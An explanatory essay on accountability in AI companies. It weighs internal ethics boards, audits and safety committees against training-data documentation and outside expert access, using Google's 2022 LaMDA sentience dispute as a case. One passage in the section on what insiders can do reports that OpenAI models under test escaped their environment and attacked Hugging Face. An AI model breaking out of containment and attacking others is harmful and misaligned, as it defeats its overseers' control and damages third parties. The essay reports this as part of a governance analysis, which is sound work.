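# External transparency versus internal ethics review in AI companies

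## What accountability requires, and the LaMDA dispute of 2022

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have long checked their own systems for harm. In this practice, known as internal ethics review, employees or appointed committees test a model, weigh its risks and advise managers on whether to release it. Critics want people outside the company to do more of the checking. They call for external transparency, which means that developers disclose the data used to train a model and let independent experts examine the model and the work behind it. The modest version of their argument is that these measures would supplement internal review, and the strong version is that they could replace it.

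Advocates of external transparency claim that outsiders would hold AI companies to account better than the companies hold themselves. Whether they are right depends on what accountability means.

### Accountability as a relationship

Calling an organisation accountable is sometimes mostly a way of praising it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, compared accountability in this loose sense to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted to find out whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone, so he needed a definition that an arrangement could fail to meet.

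He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

Bovens argues that being held to account differs from merely providing information because it carries the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone ever imposes one. He counts fines and disciplinary measures as sanctions, but also the damage that bad publicity does to a career. The forum does not have to impose the sanction itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. This is useful when the forum is a small research group that cannot fine a technology company but can publish what it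 finds.

Accountability requires transparency because a forum needs information, but transparency alone does not meet Bovens's definition. A company can publish a document without any particular body having the task of reading it or the power to ask about what is missing. Bovens also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward and not be free to give whatever account it likes. The obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit.

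Internal review can partly pass this test. Bovens recognises hierarchical accountability, in which staff answer to their managers and managers to theirs. An ethics committee that can question a product team and stop its launch holds that team to account. It is less clear whether the committee holds the company to account, since it is part of the company.

### The three mechanisms

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its developer begins with a large body of text, the training data, and cuts it into small units called tokens. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) describes this stage for one such system. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers inside it, so that later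 predictions improve. Fine-tuning usually follows, a shorter round of training on selected examples, many of which people have written or rated. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in its training. A developer may hold many checkpoints of what the public knows under a single name, and they can behave quite differently.

In internal ethics review, people whom the developer employs or appoints assess a system's harms and risks. It includes ethics boards, safety committees and internal audit. Reviewers can in principle see unreleased models, code and test results, and can object before the product is released. The company owns their findings and decides whether anyone else reads them.

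Training-data documentation is a published description of where a model's training data came from, how the developer collected and processed it, what it contains and what its legal status is. It may be one line about "public web text" or a datasheet, which is a structured set of answers about how and why someone made a dataset, what it contains and what uses suit it. Documentation does not give readers the data itself, so someone who reads that a model learned from internet forums still cannot search that forum text for a particular sentence.

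Outside expert access means that a developer lets people from other organisations, called third-party evaluators, examine a system. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect or modify the model itself, including its weights and activations, the values the network computes as it processes an input. Outside-the-box access covers resources beyond the model, such as its training data, code, internal test results and the staff who worked on it.

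### The LaMDA dispute

In 2022 a dispute between Google and one of its engineers tested these requirements, although none of the parties described it that way. LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was Google's system for building chatbots, and was not open to the public. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in the company's Responsible AI organisation, began chatting with it in the autumn of 2021 to see whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful speech. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that he noticed LaMDA producing text about its own rights and personhood, and pressed further.

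In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior executives *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), a document containing a long interview with the chatbot. The interview includes replies about loneliness, daily meditation and a fear of being turned off, which LaMDA's output compared to death. Lemoine's covering text was more careful than the headlines that followed. He conceded that nobody could yet answer the title's question definitively, and asked that people examine it.

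Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Jen Gennai, its head of Responsible Innovation, looked into Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient and dismissed it. A spokesman told Tiku that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns under the company's AI Principles, and that Lemoine had been told there was no evidence for sentience "and lots of evidence against it". Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google, and approached experts outside the company. On 6 June Google placed him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy. The *Washington Post* published Tiku's story five days later. Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July, which *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (Kantrowitz, 2022) was first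 to report.

Google defended its process by telling Metz (2022), in *No, Google's AI is not sentient*, that LaMDA had undergone 11 "distinct AI principles reviews", along with testing for quality, safety and factual accuracy. Its statement on Lemoine's dismissal, which Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* printed in full, repeated the figure, called his claim "wholly unfounded" and pointed to a published research paper. Google did not explain in either statement what the 11 reviews had examined or found, or whether any had dealt with sentience. Lemoine complained, in remarks that Friendly Letter's *Has an AI program gone sentient* reproduced, that when he asked which definition of sentience the company was using and what experiments it had run, he got silence or corporate phrases. Outsiders could not check his account of this private argument.

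Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found that AI experts, who normally disagree about a lot, almost all sided with Google's reviewers against Lemoine's claim. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts", arguing that such systems only predict patterns in language. The experts relied on public knowledge about language models, but they could not tell whether Google had reached the same conclusion carefully.

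Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2021, read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program. She was also concerned, because people would increasingly encounter systems that give a strong illusion of a mind. As a remedy, she proposed to Tiku data transparency that would let people trace a model's output back to its input, "not just for questions of sentience, but also biases and behavior". A few days later, in *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, Gebru and Mitchell (2022) complained that companies were racing to deploy ever larger models without documenting the training data.

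### What internal reviewers could see

Google's reviewers had by far the best access to the evidence. They could have read the raw chat logs, compared versions of the model and spoken to the engineers who trained it. Even identifying which LaMDA Lemoine had been talking to took inside knowledge, because his chat screen listed several models and the research paper described how to build LaMDA models rather than a single finished product.

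They lacked distance. In *The LaMDA Moment*, a retrospective written three years later, Pass observes that when a claim of sentience arises inside a private laboratory, the laboratory is both the subject of the evaluation and its judge. The conflict of interest could run either way. A company might want to bury a claim that would bring moral and legal trouble, or it might profit from the impression that its product is nearly a mind. Agüera y Arcas had just written in *The Economist* that, in using LaMDA, he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. Gebru and Mitchell add that calling a product sentient suggests that any wrongdoing is the work of an independent being, when people at a company built it and made the decisions. In Bovens's terms, the claim wrongly treats the product, rather than those people, as the actor answerable to the forum.

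### What the published data description revealed

The paper Google pointed to, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), provides a real case for testing Mitchell's proposal. An appendix divides the pre-training data into six categories. The data totaled 1.56 trillion words, from 2.97 billion documents and 1.12 billion dialogues.

| Category | Share | What the breakdown leaves out |
|---|---|---|
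| Dialogue from public forums | 50% | Which forums, from which years, on what subjects |
| C4, a filtered crawl of the web | 12.5% | Relatively little, since outsiders can inspect C4 |
| Code documents from question-and-answer sites, tutorials and similar | 12.5% | Which sites |
| English Wikipedia | 12.5% | The date of the copy |
| English web documents | 6.25% | Which sites, and how Google chose them |
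| Non-English web documents | 6.25% | Which languages, and in what proportions |

The appendix does not state whether the percentages are shares of words, documents or something else. If they are shares of words, LaMDA's training data included about 780 billion words of forum conversation.

That figure partly explains Lemoine's transcript. People in forums talk about their families, their loneliness and their fear of death, and a model that predicts forum talk will produce similar sentences. When asked what gave it pleasure, LaMDA mentioned spending time with friends and family. Thoppilan and colleagues had seen the same tendency in a harmless setting. They gave LaMDA the role of Mount Everest for an educational demonstration, and it sometimes slipped out of character. They thought the likely cause was that most of the training data represents "people acting as people (and not as mountains)".

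The breakdown, which lists six categories and their percentages, is too coarse to show whether the training data included science fiction in which a computer dreads being switched off, or threads in which users argued about conscious machines. The kind of tracing Mitchell wanted, for which tools now exist, requires the text itself or an index of it. Evans, a careful reader, hedged even on the simpler question of whether Google had used private conversations from services such as Gmail. Although the paper describes its dialogue data as public, Evans's *Notes on Google's LaMDA paper* says only that it "looks like" Google had not.

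Readers could learn more from the paper's account of fine-tuning than from the list of sources. Google paid crowdworkers to rate replies as sensible, specific and interesting, and the instructions defined an interesting reply as one likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or one that was unexpected, witty or insightful. The model learned to predict these ratings. When it answered a user it generated several candidate replies, discarded those with a low predicted safety score, and ranked the rest by

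3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the predicted probability that a rater would approve. A reply about a secret fear of death might well score highly on the last term. A separate round of training taught LaMDA to check its factual claims against outside sources, but with an exemption. If a claim concerned only the persona that LaMDA was improvising, the workers marked the reply as good and moved on. Statements about daily meditation would seem to fall under that exemption.

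This shows that a system without feelings, trained in this way, could be expected to produce such sentences, though it doesn't prove that LaMDA felt nothing. If a system with feelings might produce them too, the transcript is weak evidence for either conclusion. A reader could work this out from published documentation alone.

Documentation bears more directly on the complaint that Lemoine raised after his dismissal. Prater (2022), in *Google's AI chatbot*, reports his allegation that LaMDA had produced crude stereotypes of Black people and Muslims, and that the data lacked contributions from many of the world's cultures. The breakdown of the data provides evidence here, since more than 90 percent was in English and only one category was expressly non-English. According to the paper, Google chose this mix to make the model strong at dialogue while keeping its ability at other tasks, such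 as writing code. A forum with the power to ask questions could have used this information to ask who had considered the effect of that choice on speakers of other languages, but readers of the appendix had no such power.

### What outside experts could have tested

Lemoine's interview was poor evidence because of how he made it. He stated in the published version that he and a collaborator had combined several chat sessions and edited some of their own prompts, but none of LaMDA's replies. Mind Matters' *When LaMDA “Talked” to a Google Engineer, Turns Out It Had Help* (2022) quotes a news report that says there were nine conversations over two days and that some exchanges appeared out of order. One early, strongly leading prompt told LaMDA that Lemoine assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true.

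An evaluator with black-box access could have tested much of this in an afternoon by asking the same questions many times, both in neutral wording and with the assumption reversed, and counting how often each answer appeared. Tiku made a small start when Lemoine invited her to try the system. She asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it replied that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot she seemed to want. When she followed his advice on phrasing, the conversation flowed. Two sessions by one journalist are not an experiment, but in his explanation Lemoine conceded that the system's answers depended on how the questioner approached it.

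An expert with access to checkpoints could have run a finer test, putting Lemoine's questions to LaMDA after pre-training and again after fine-tuning. This would have helped show whether its talk of feelings came from the forum text or from the raters' preference for interesting replies. Nobody outside Google could run this test, but Thoppilan and colleagues had made the same comparison for role-play. They gave each version a single greeting in the voice of Mount Everest, and raters judged 91 percent of the fine-tuned version's messages consistent with the role, against 85 percent for the version with only pre-training. Most of LaMDA's tendency to adopt a persona was therefore present before raters' judgements were used in training.

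In 2022, white-box access to LaMDA would have been less useful to outsiders than Google's records. When LaMDA's output included the claim that its code contained variables for tracking emotions, Lemoine replied that the system was a network with many billions of weights, and that if any of them corresponded to feelings, nobody knew how to find them. An outside expert with access to the weights would have faced the same difficulty. With the unedited logs and the reports of the 11 reviews, an outsider could have judged whether Google had looked into the matter properly, a separate and much easier question than whether LaMDA was sentient.

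Google offered none of this, and when Lemoine took the matter to outside experts himself, Google put him on leave. Companies had other options at the time. In May 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, had opened one of its own language models to academics, civil society groups and government organisations.

### Why the question of sentience would have stayed open

Even if Google had published all the training data and given the weights to a panel of independent scientists, they would have had no test for sentience. According to Theos' *Is there anybody in there* (2022), Lemoine himself said there could be no scientific evidence on whether LaMDA was sentient, because scientists have no accepted definition of sentience. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who did not share Lemoine's conclusion, took a similar view in The Batch's *Can an AI System Be Sentient?* He held that the sentience of an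 AI system is a philosophical question rather than a scientific one, because a scientific hypothesis must be one that evidence could prove false.

The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu disagreed, at least about LaMDA, because they thought the way it worked gave good reason to deny that it was conscious. It analysed human conversation statistically and produced strings of symbols, and they compared it to the man in John Searle's 1980 thought experiment who follows rules to answer messages in Chinese without understanding a word. If they are right, technical facts do matter, and better documentation would establish them more firmly. But the facts about LaMDA's mechanism were hardly in dispute. Their argument depends on the premise that manipulating symbols is not enough for experience, and no amount of access to a model will establish that. Mitchell expected the division to last, predicting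 that if one person perceives consciousness today, more will tomorrow, with no agreement any time soon (Michigan Public, 2022).

### Five questions

Google's conduct was a better subject for a forum than LaMDA's inner life, and Bovens's definition supplies most of the questions to ask about it. But he was writing about public bodies, which often answer to courts, parliaments and audit offices they did not appoint. An AI company can often pick its own examiners and bind them to secrecy, so a test for companies must also cover who appoints the examiners and what gets published. Five questions apply equally to an ethics board, a published data description and a visiting team of experts.

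1. What can the forum see? Google's reviewers could see everything about LaMDA, and the public could see a research paper and an edited transcript.
2. Who chose it? Google's own executives and staff judged Lemoine's claim, and nobody outside the company had a say in who they were.
3. May it speak publicly? The company's spokesmen announced the verdict. Lemoine, who disagreed with it, was under a duty of confidentiality.
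4. Must the company answer? Reporters put questions to Google, which could reply with a count of its reviews and stop there.
5. What follows if the forum finds the company at fault? Google had some weeks of awkward publicity, which Bovens would accept as an informal consequence. The only formal sanction in the affair fell on Lemoine.

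## Internal ethics review: its powers and its weaknesses

The 11 reviews that Google cited in defence of LaMDA all concerned one product. Companies also have internal bodies that advise on policy, judge whether a model is safe enough to release, or check that the company follows its own rules. Their powers differ considerably, so when a company announces that a system has passed review, it matters which kind of body reviewed it.

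### Four forms of internal review

Executives appoint an ethics board to advise them, often choosing academics and other outsiders. The board sees what the company brings to it, and it can rarely stop a release. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) note in *How to design an AI ethics board* that such a body usually cannot force the company's directors to do anything. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, but they concern posts on Facebook and Instagram, not the release of AI models.

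Microsoft's sensitive-uses process is an example of case-by-case product review. Employees must report a project that could deny someone an important opportunity such as a job or a loan, cause physical or psychological injury, or infringe human rights. Specialists in the company's Office of Responsible AI then study the plans and can recommend conditions or a refusal. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. As employees, the reviewers can see nearly everything about a project once somebody reports it, but they need senior executives' support to stop it.

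A safety committee judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and OpenAI has two. The company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which receives one report on what a new model can do and another on the planned safeguards, and then makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's own policy, its leaders make the final decision and can do so without the group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines this policy and those of 11 other developers. The second committee, the Safety and Security Committee, consists of directors and can demand reports from executives, whose decisions the board can reverse. OpenAI created it in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards and advise the full board (Fortune, 2024). Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to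 examine and who left the committee that September.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains what internal audit means in corporate governance. It is a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management works, stays independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors. He places it in the Three Lines Model, which is popular in finance. The first line is the staff who build and sell a product and are responsible for its risks, and the second is the specialists who advise and challenge them. Internal auditors are the third line, and they check on both groups and report to the board. Under the profession's standards, the board approves the hiring and dismissal of the head of audit, and auditors may see any record and question any employee, although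 they cannot stop a release themselves, as the directors can.

### An audit from start to finish

Many writers on AI use "internal audit" more loosely, for any inspection by a company's own staff. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in this sense and gives the most detailed published account of what such an inspection would involve. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, among them Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The paper illustrates its procedure with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients, one who wants software that screens families for signs of child abuse and another who wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

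The audit begins with scoping. The product team gives the auditors its plans and a statement of the ethical principles it intends to follow. Before doing much with the system itself, the auditors write a review of its intended use and an assessment of whom it might harm and how badly. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions. At this stage, the photo booth could do little worse than annoy or exclude customers, whereas a bad screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

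In the next stage, mapping, the auditors record who is responsible for each part of the system and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. The screening tool can fail by flagging an innocent family or by missing a child who is being hurt, and engineers can often reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Raji and colleagues point out that this choice depends on values, which cannot be inferred from the accuracy figures alone. The smile detector may fail people with autism, or people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common.

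The auditors then collect the product team's documents and check that none are missing. These include a datasheet for the training data and a model card, which is a short report on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. If any are missing, the auditors can make the team write them or write them themselves. The imaginary smile detector was trained on a real collection of celebrity photographs. The collection is fairly balanced by sex, at 58 percent female, but 78 percent of the people in it are 45 or younger, so the detector may work less well for older people who use the photo booth.

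In testing, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they predicted. They might show the smile detector pictures chosen to confuse it, and give the screening tool invented families that differ in race or income to see whether it treats them differently. They rate each risk by combining how likely the failure looks in the tests with how serious it looked in the earlier assessment.

In the final stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on fixes with the engineers. For the photo booth, this could mean training on more varied faces and asking customers for permission before the camera takes pictures automatically. The consultancy could then go ahead with the booth, but it might suspend or cancel the screening tool. All the audit documents go into a history file, an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices, so that someone can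 later reconstruct who decided what.

The procedure covers evidence thoroughly but barely addresses the auditors' power. They present their findings to managers and product teams, but the procedure doesn't oblige managers to act on them. Both clients are fictional, so the paper describes what an audit would contain without showing that one has ever stopped a product. Raji and colleagues also leave open how a company should choose which systems to audit and how large a gap in performance between groups it should tolerate.

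### What only insiders can do

Still, the case for internal review is strong. Raji and colleagues argue that outside auditors usually get only black-box access, because companies protect their training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. Outside auditors also tend to arrive after launch, when the system may already have hurt people. An insider can read confidential documents and get the design changed while that is still easy. For example, it is easier to add a request for customers' permission to a photo booth's screen before launch than to update a thousand booths afterwards.

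Some harms occur before there is a product for outsiders to examine. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An audit of OpenAI's released products would not have covered that environment. Insiders could have inspected it beforehand, although they did not prevent the escape.

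Internal committees have also influenced decisions. Schuett and colleagues report that a review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They add that an engineer can take a complaint to an internal body without breaching confidentiality, which is useful when the information would be dangerous if made public.

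Insiders do not always run the checks they are able to run. Raji and colleagues cite an earlier audit, by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, that found commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The companies could have run the same test before selling the systems, but outsiders with no special access were the ones who published the result.

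### Advisers whom the company can ignore

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year and advise the company on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

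The episode shows how completely a company-appointed ethics council depends on management. Google's executives chose the members, and when the choice became embarrassing they abolished the council without needing anyone else's approval. People often cite the episode as proof that ethics boards do not work, but it is weak evidence for that because the council never reviewed anything.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, is a better test because its ethics board worked for three years. In June 2022, the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned, according to Schuett and colleagues. The board had no binding power, but its members could resign publicly, and the damage to Axon's reputation led the company to pause the project after their advice had failed to. The resignations also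 destroyed the board. Axon later set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Employees have less freedom than outside advisers because they depend on the company for their salaries. In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru also co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. It criticised developers for using training datasets too large to document. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if the company would not meet her conditions.

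Both sides agree on roughly that much. Google replied in December that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect, and complained of an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had been given one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues answered that Google had often approved papers at equally short notice. An academic conference accepted the paper after its own peer review.

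Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 after an investigation of about five weeks. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used software to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about racial and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal.

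The conflict of interest existed whichever side was right about the two-week rule. Google paid Gebru and Mitchell to criticise its technology, decided which of their criticisms they could publish under its name, and could end their employment when the disagreement became serious. Less than a year before Gebru left, she and Mitchell had warned, with Raji and colleagues, that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit and that audits can turn into reputation management. Outsiders cannot settle every point in dispute, and if Google's account of Mitchell's conduct is accurate, many employers would have dismissed her.

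Dismissing even a few reviewers can affect the rest. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, the researchers said the dismissals would make others afraid to raise concerns, while the company alleged a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

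OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson told her, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for repeating the original story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. When Constantin updated her article on 18 August, the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

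Both versions have senior staff within existing teams taking charge of particular risks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the reorganisation by arguing that more advanced technology needed more robust safeguards. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". His argument deserves to be taken seriously because it is the usual one for internal review, that specialists who work beside the people building a model will notice problems sooner and find it easier to change the design.

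The specialists who are supposed to challenge the model builders will also find it harder to stand apart from the project. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had merged safety and research under a single vice president in July, as its previous head of safety left. In the terms of the Three Lines Model, these specialists now share a boss with the people they are supposed to challenge. Constantin saw a further problem, which was that no single team had a full view of the risks any more. A specialist in biological risk and a specialist in hacking may each approve a model that is dangerous because it can do both.

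OpenAI had broken up safety teams before. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and moved the remaining members to other research groups. That October Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for very advanced AI, said that the company was disbanding it and that staff would be "distributed among other teams", as Fortune (2024) reported. Moving staff to other teams doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety work, but OpenAI had no obligation to tell outsiders who was now doing it. In August 2026 reporters who cover the company could not find out whether one of its main safety teams still existed, and OpenAI named the executive in charge only when it disputed the story.

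### What companies promise in writing

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 12 developers published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Internal audit was among the weakest areas, and seven developers scored zero there.

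| Developer | Internal audit | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 12% |
| xAI | 10% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 35% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 23% |
| Amazon | 0% | 21% |
| Naver | 0% | 18% |
| Meta | 0% | 15% |
| Magic | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 7% |

Even the top score is based on little evidence. Microsoft's framework is subject to the company's general governance procedures, including internal audit, but leaves unclear whether auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed the required steps. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to auditing compliance with its policy, but compliance doesn't show that the policy works.

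Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company that scored zero may do more than it writes down. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia very probably employ internal auditors, since internal audit is standard in large listed companies, but their frameworks do not give those auditors any part in checking AI risk.

OpenAI's results are the most uneven. It scored 90 percent for both its Safety Advisory Group and the directors' committee, but zero for internal audit. On paper, it has plenty of people to give advice and receive reports, but nobody independent of management whose job is to check whether the reports are true.

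Frameworks can also become less informative. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review its decisions. The version that replaced it refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell which committee to ask about.

### Proposals for stronger boards and auditors

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer that adopted the best governance practice of each of its rivals would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. One explanation they offer is that AI companies have not adopted methods that already exist in other industries. Two sets of proposals follow the same reasoning.

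Schuett and colleagues treat the ethics board as a design problem. A company has to decide the board's responsibilities, legal form, members, resources and decision-making process, and whether its decisions are binding. The board could be a separate legal entity with a contract, which would probably make it harder to abolish quickly. It could communicate directly with the directors' risk committee, and perhaps have the right to veto or delay a release. A rule requiring Axon to consult its ethics board before announcing a new weapon would have addressed the members' exact complaint.

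Part-time members of an internal ethics board may lack the time and expertise for a serious review, and other teams may become careless if they think the board will catch their mistakes. If the company's directors care mainly about profit or prestige, a board that can only advise them will achieve little. A veto would help, but the company has to be willing to grant one.

Internal audit addresses a different weakness, dependence on management. Most directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to supervise. Schuett wants auditors to give directors a second source of information and employees a place to take complaints other than their manager. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because well-run companies may be more likely to employ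 good auditors. Schuett also warns that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors could examine. They could test a model's dangerous abilities, which gives the most direct evidence but requires scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date as people discover new ways around the safeguards. They could instead examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, activity logs and emergency plans. This kind of audit would have been the relevant one for OpenAI's test environment. Or they could check who has the authority to release a model and who can override a warning, which costs less and stays accurate for longer.

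Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company that audited once a year could release three models between audits. They recommend auditing different things at different intervals. They also see advantages in having an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists and controls how much sensitive material each of them sees. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance, though it doesn't require an internal audit team.

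An auditor with all these protections could still have trouble convincing anyone outside the company. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that the public and other outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies conduct them in different ways and partly because they rarely share the results. Reporting to the board solves neither problem. It makes managers accountable to directors, who may keep every finding to themselves.

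## What training-data documentation reveals

A company can keep an internal audit private, but it writes training-data documentation for outsiders to read freely. Mitchell called for this kind of transparency during the LaMDA dispute. More detailed documentation reveals more, though even a vague description helps with a few questions.

### What a datasheet covers

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the creators of every machine-learning dataset write a datasheet for it, as electronics manufacturers do for even the simplest component. A component's datasheet lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper's questions for dataset creators fall into seven sections, which cover a dataset from conception to maintenance. The non-profit LAION answered a full set of them in an appendix to *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced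 its 2022 collection of 5.8 billion captioned images from the web.

| Section | What the creators explain | What LAION answered |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset and who paid for it | Researchers needed an open alternative to companies' private collections; Hugging Face and Stability AI sponsored it |
| Composition | What the items are, how many there are, and whether they include sensitive material or identifiable people | Links to images, with captions; some content is sexually explicit, racist or abusive; face recognition could identify people |
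| Collection | How, when and from whom they got the data, and whether people consented | LAION filtered links from a public crawl of the web; it did not notify individuals |
| Preprocessing | What they removed, changed or labelled | LAION removed some images for safety and tagged others |
| Uses | Which tasks suit the dataset and which do not | Research only; no finished products, surveillance or military work |
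| Distribution | Who can have the dataset, and on what legal terms | Anyone, under an open licence; LAION does not own the images |
| Maintenance | Who hosts the dataset, corrects it and updates it | Hugging Face hosts the links and captions |

Gebru and colleagues tested their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the final version spreads them among the others. After taking legal advice, Gebru and colleagues also dropped questions that asked outright whether a dataset complied with regulations, and asked for the relevant facts instead. The creators of a photo dataset should therefore state whether the people in it consented, but they don't have to say whether the law required consent.

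For the people who build a dataset, the main purpose of a datasheet's questions is to make them think. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, and opposed automating the answers, because a team that has to explain its plans may decide to change them. In this respect, a datasheet is a tool of internal review. Outsiders depend on how fully the team answers. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that creators of public datasets described uses most fully, followed by motivation. They wrote least about collection and processing, and often nothing at all, although outsiders need those two sections to judge whether the data was obtained fairly.

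A datasheet describes a dataset, which several developers may use for different models. A model card covers a single trained model, and a system card is a developer's broader report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Data Transparency*, point out that datasheets mainly serve the people who build AI systems. Members of the public usually start from a product, so even an excellent datasheet is of no use to them unless a model card or system card lists the datasets that went into the product.

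### Documentation debt

Datasheet questions suit teams that gather their data with some care. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that people who scrape a dataset from websites often cannot find out who wrote the text or ask for consent. The problem gets worse as datasets grow. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Gebru's departure from Google, uses the term "documentation debt" for what happens when developers collect data without documenting it until the dataset is too large to document afterwards. Reading LaMDA's 2.97 billion pre-training documents at one a minute, eight hours every day, would take about 17,000 years.

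Bender and colleagues argue that documentation makes accountability possible, and that without it people harmed by a model have no recourse because nobody can study the data behind the harm. They propose that developers budget for documentation when planning a dataset and collect only as much data as they can document thoroughly within that budget. Developers who expect more data to produce better models have a reason to reject this limit.

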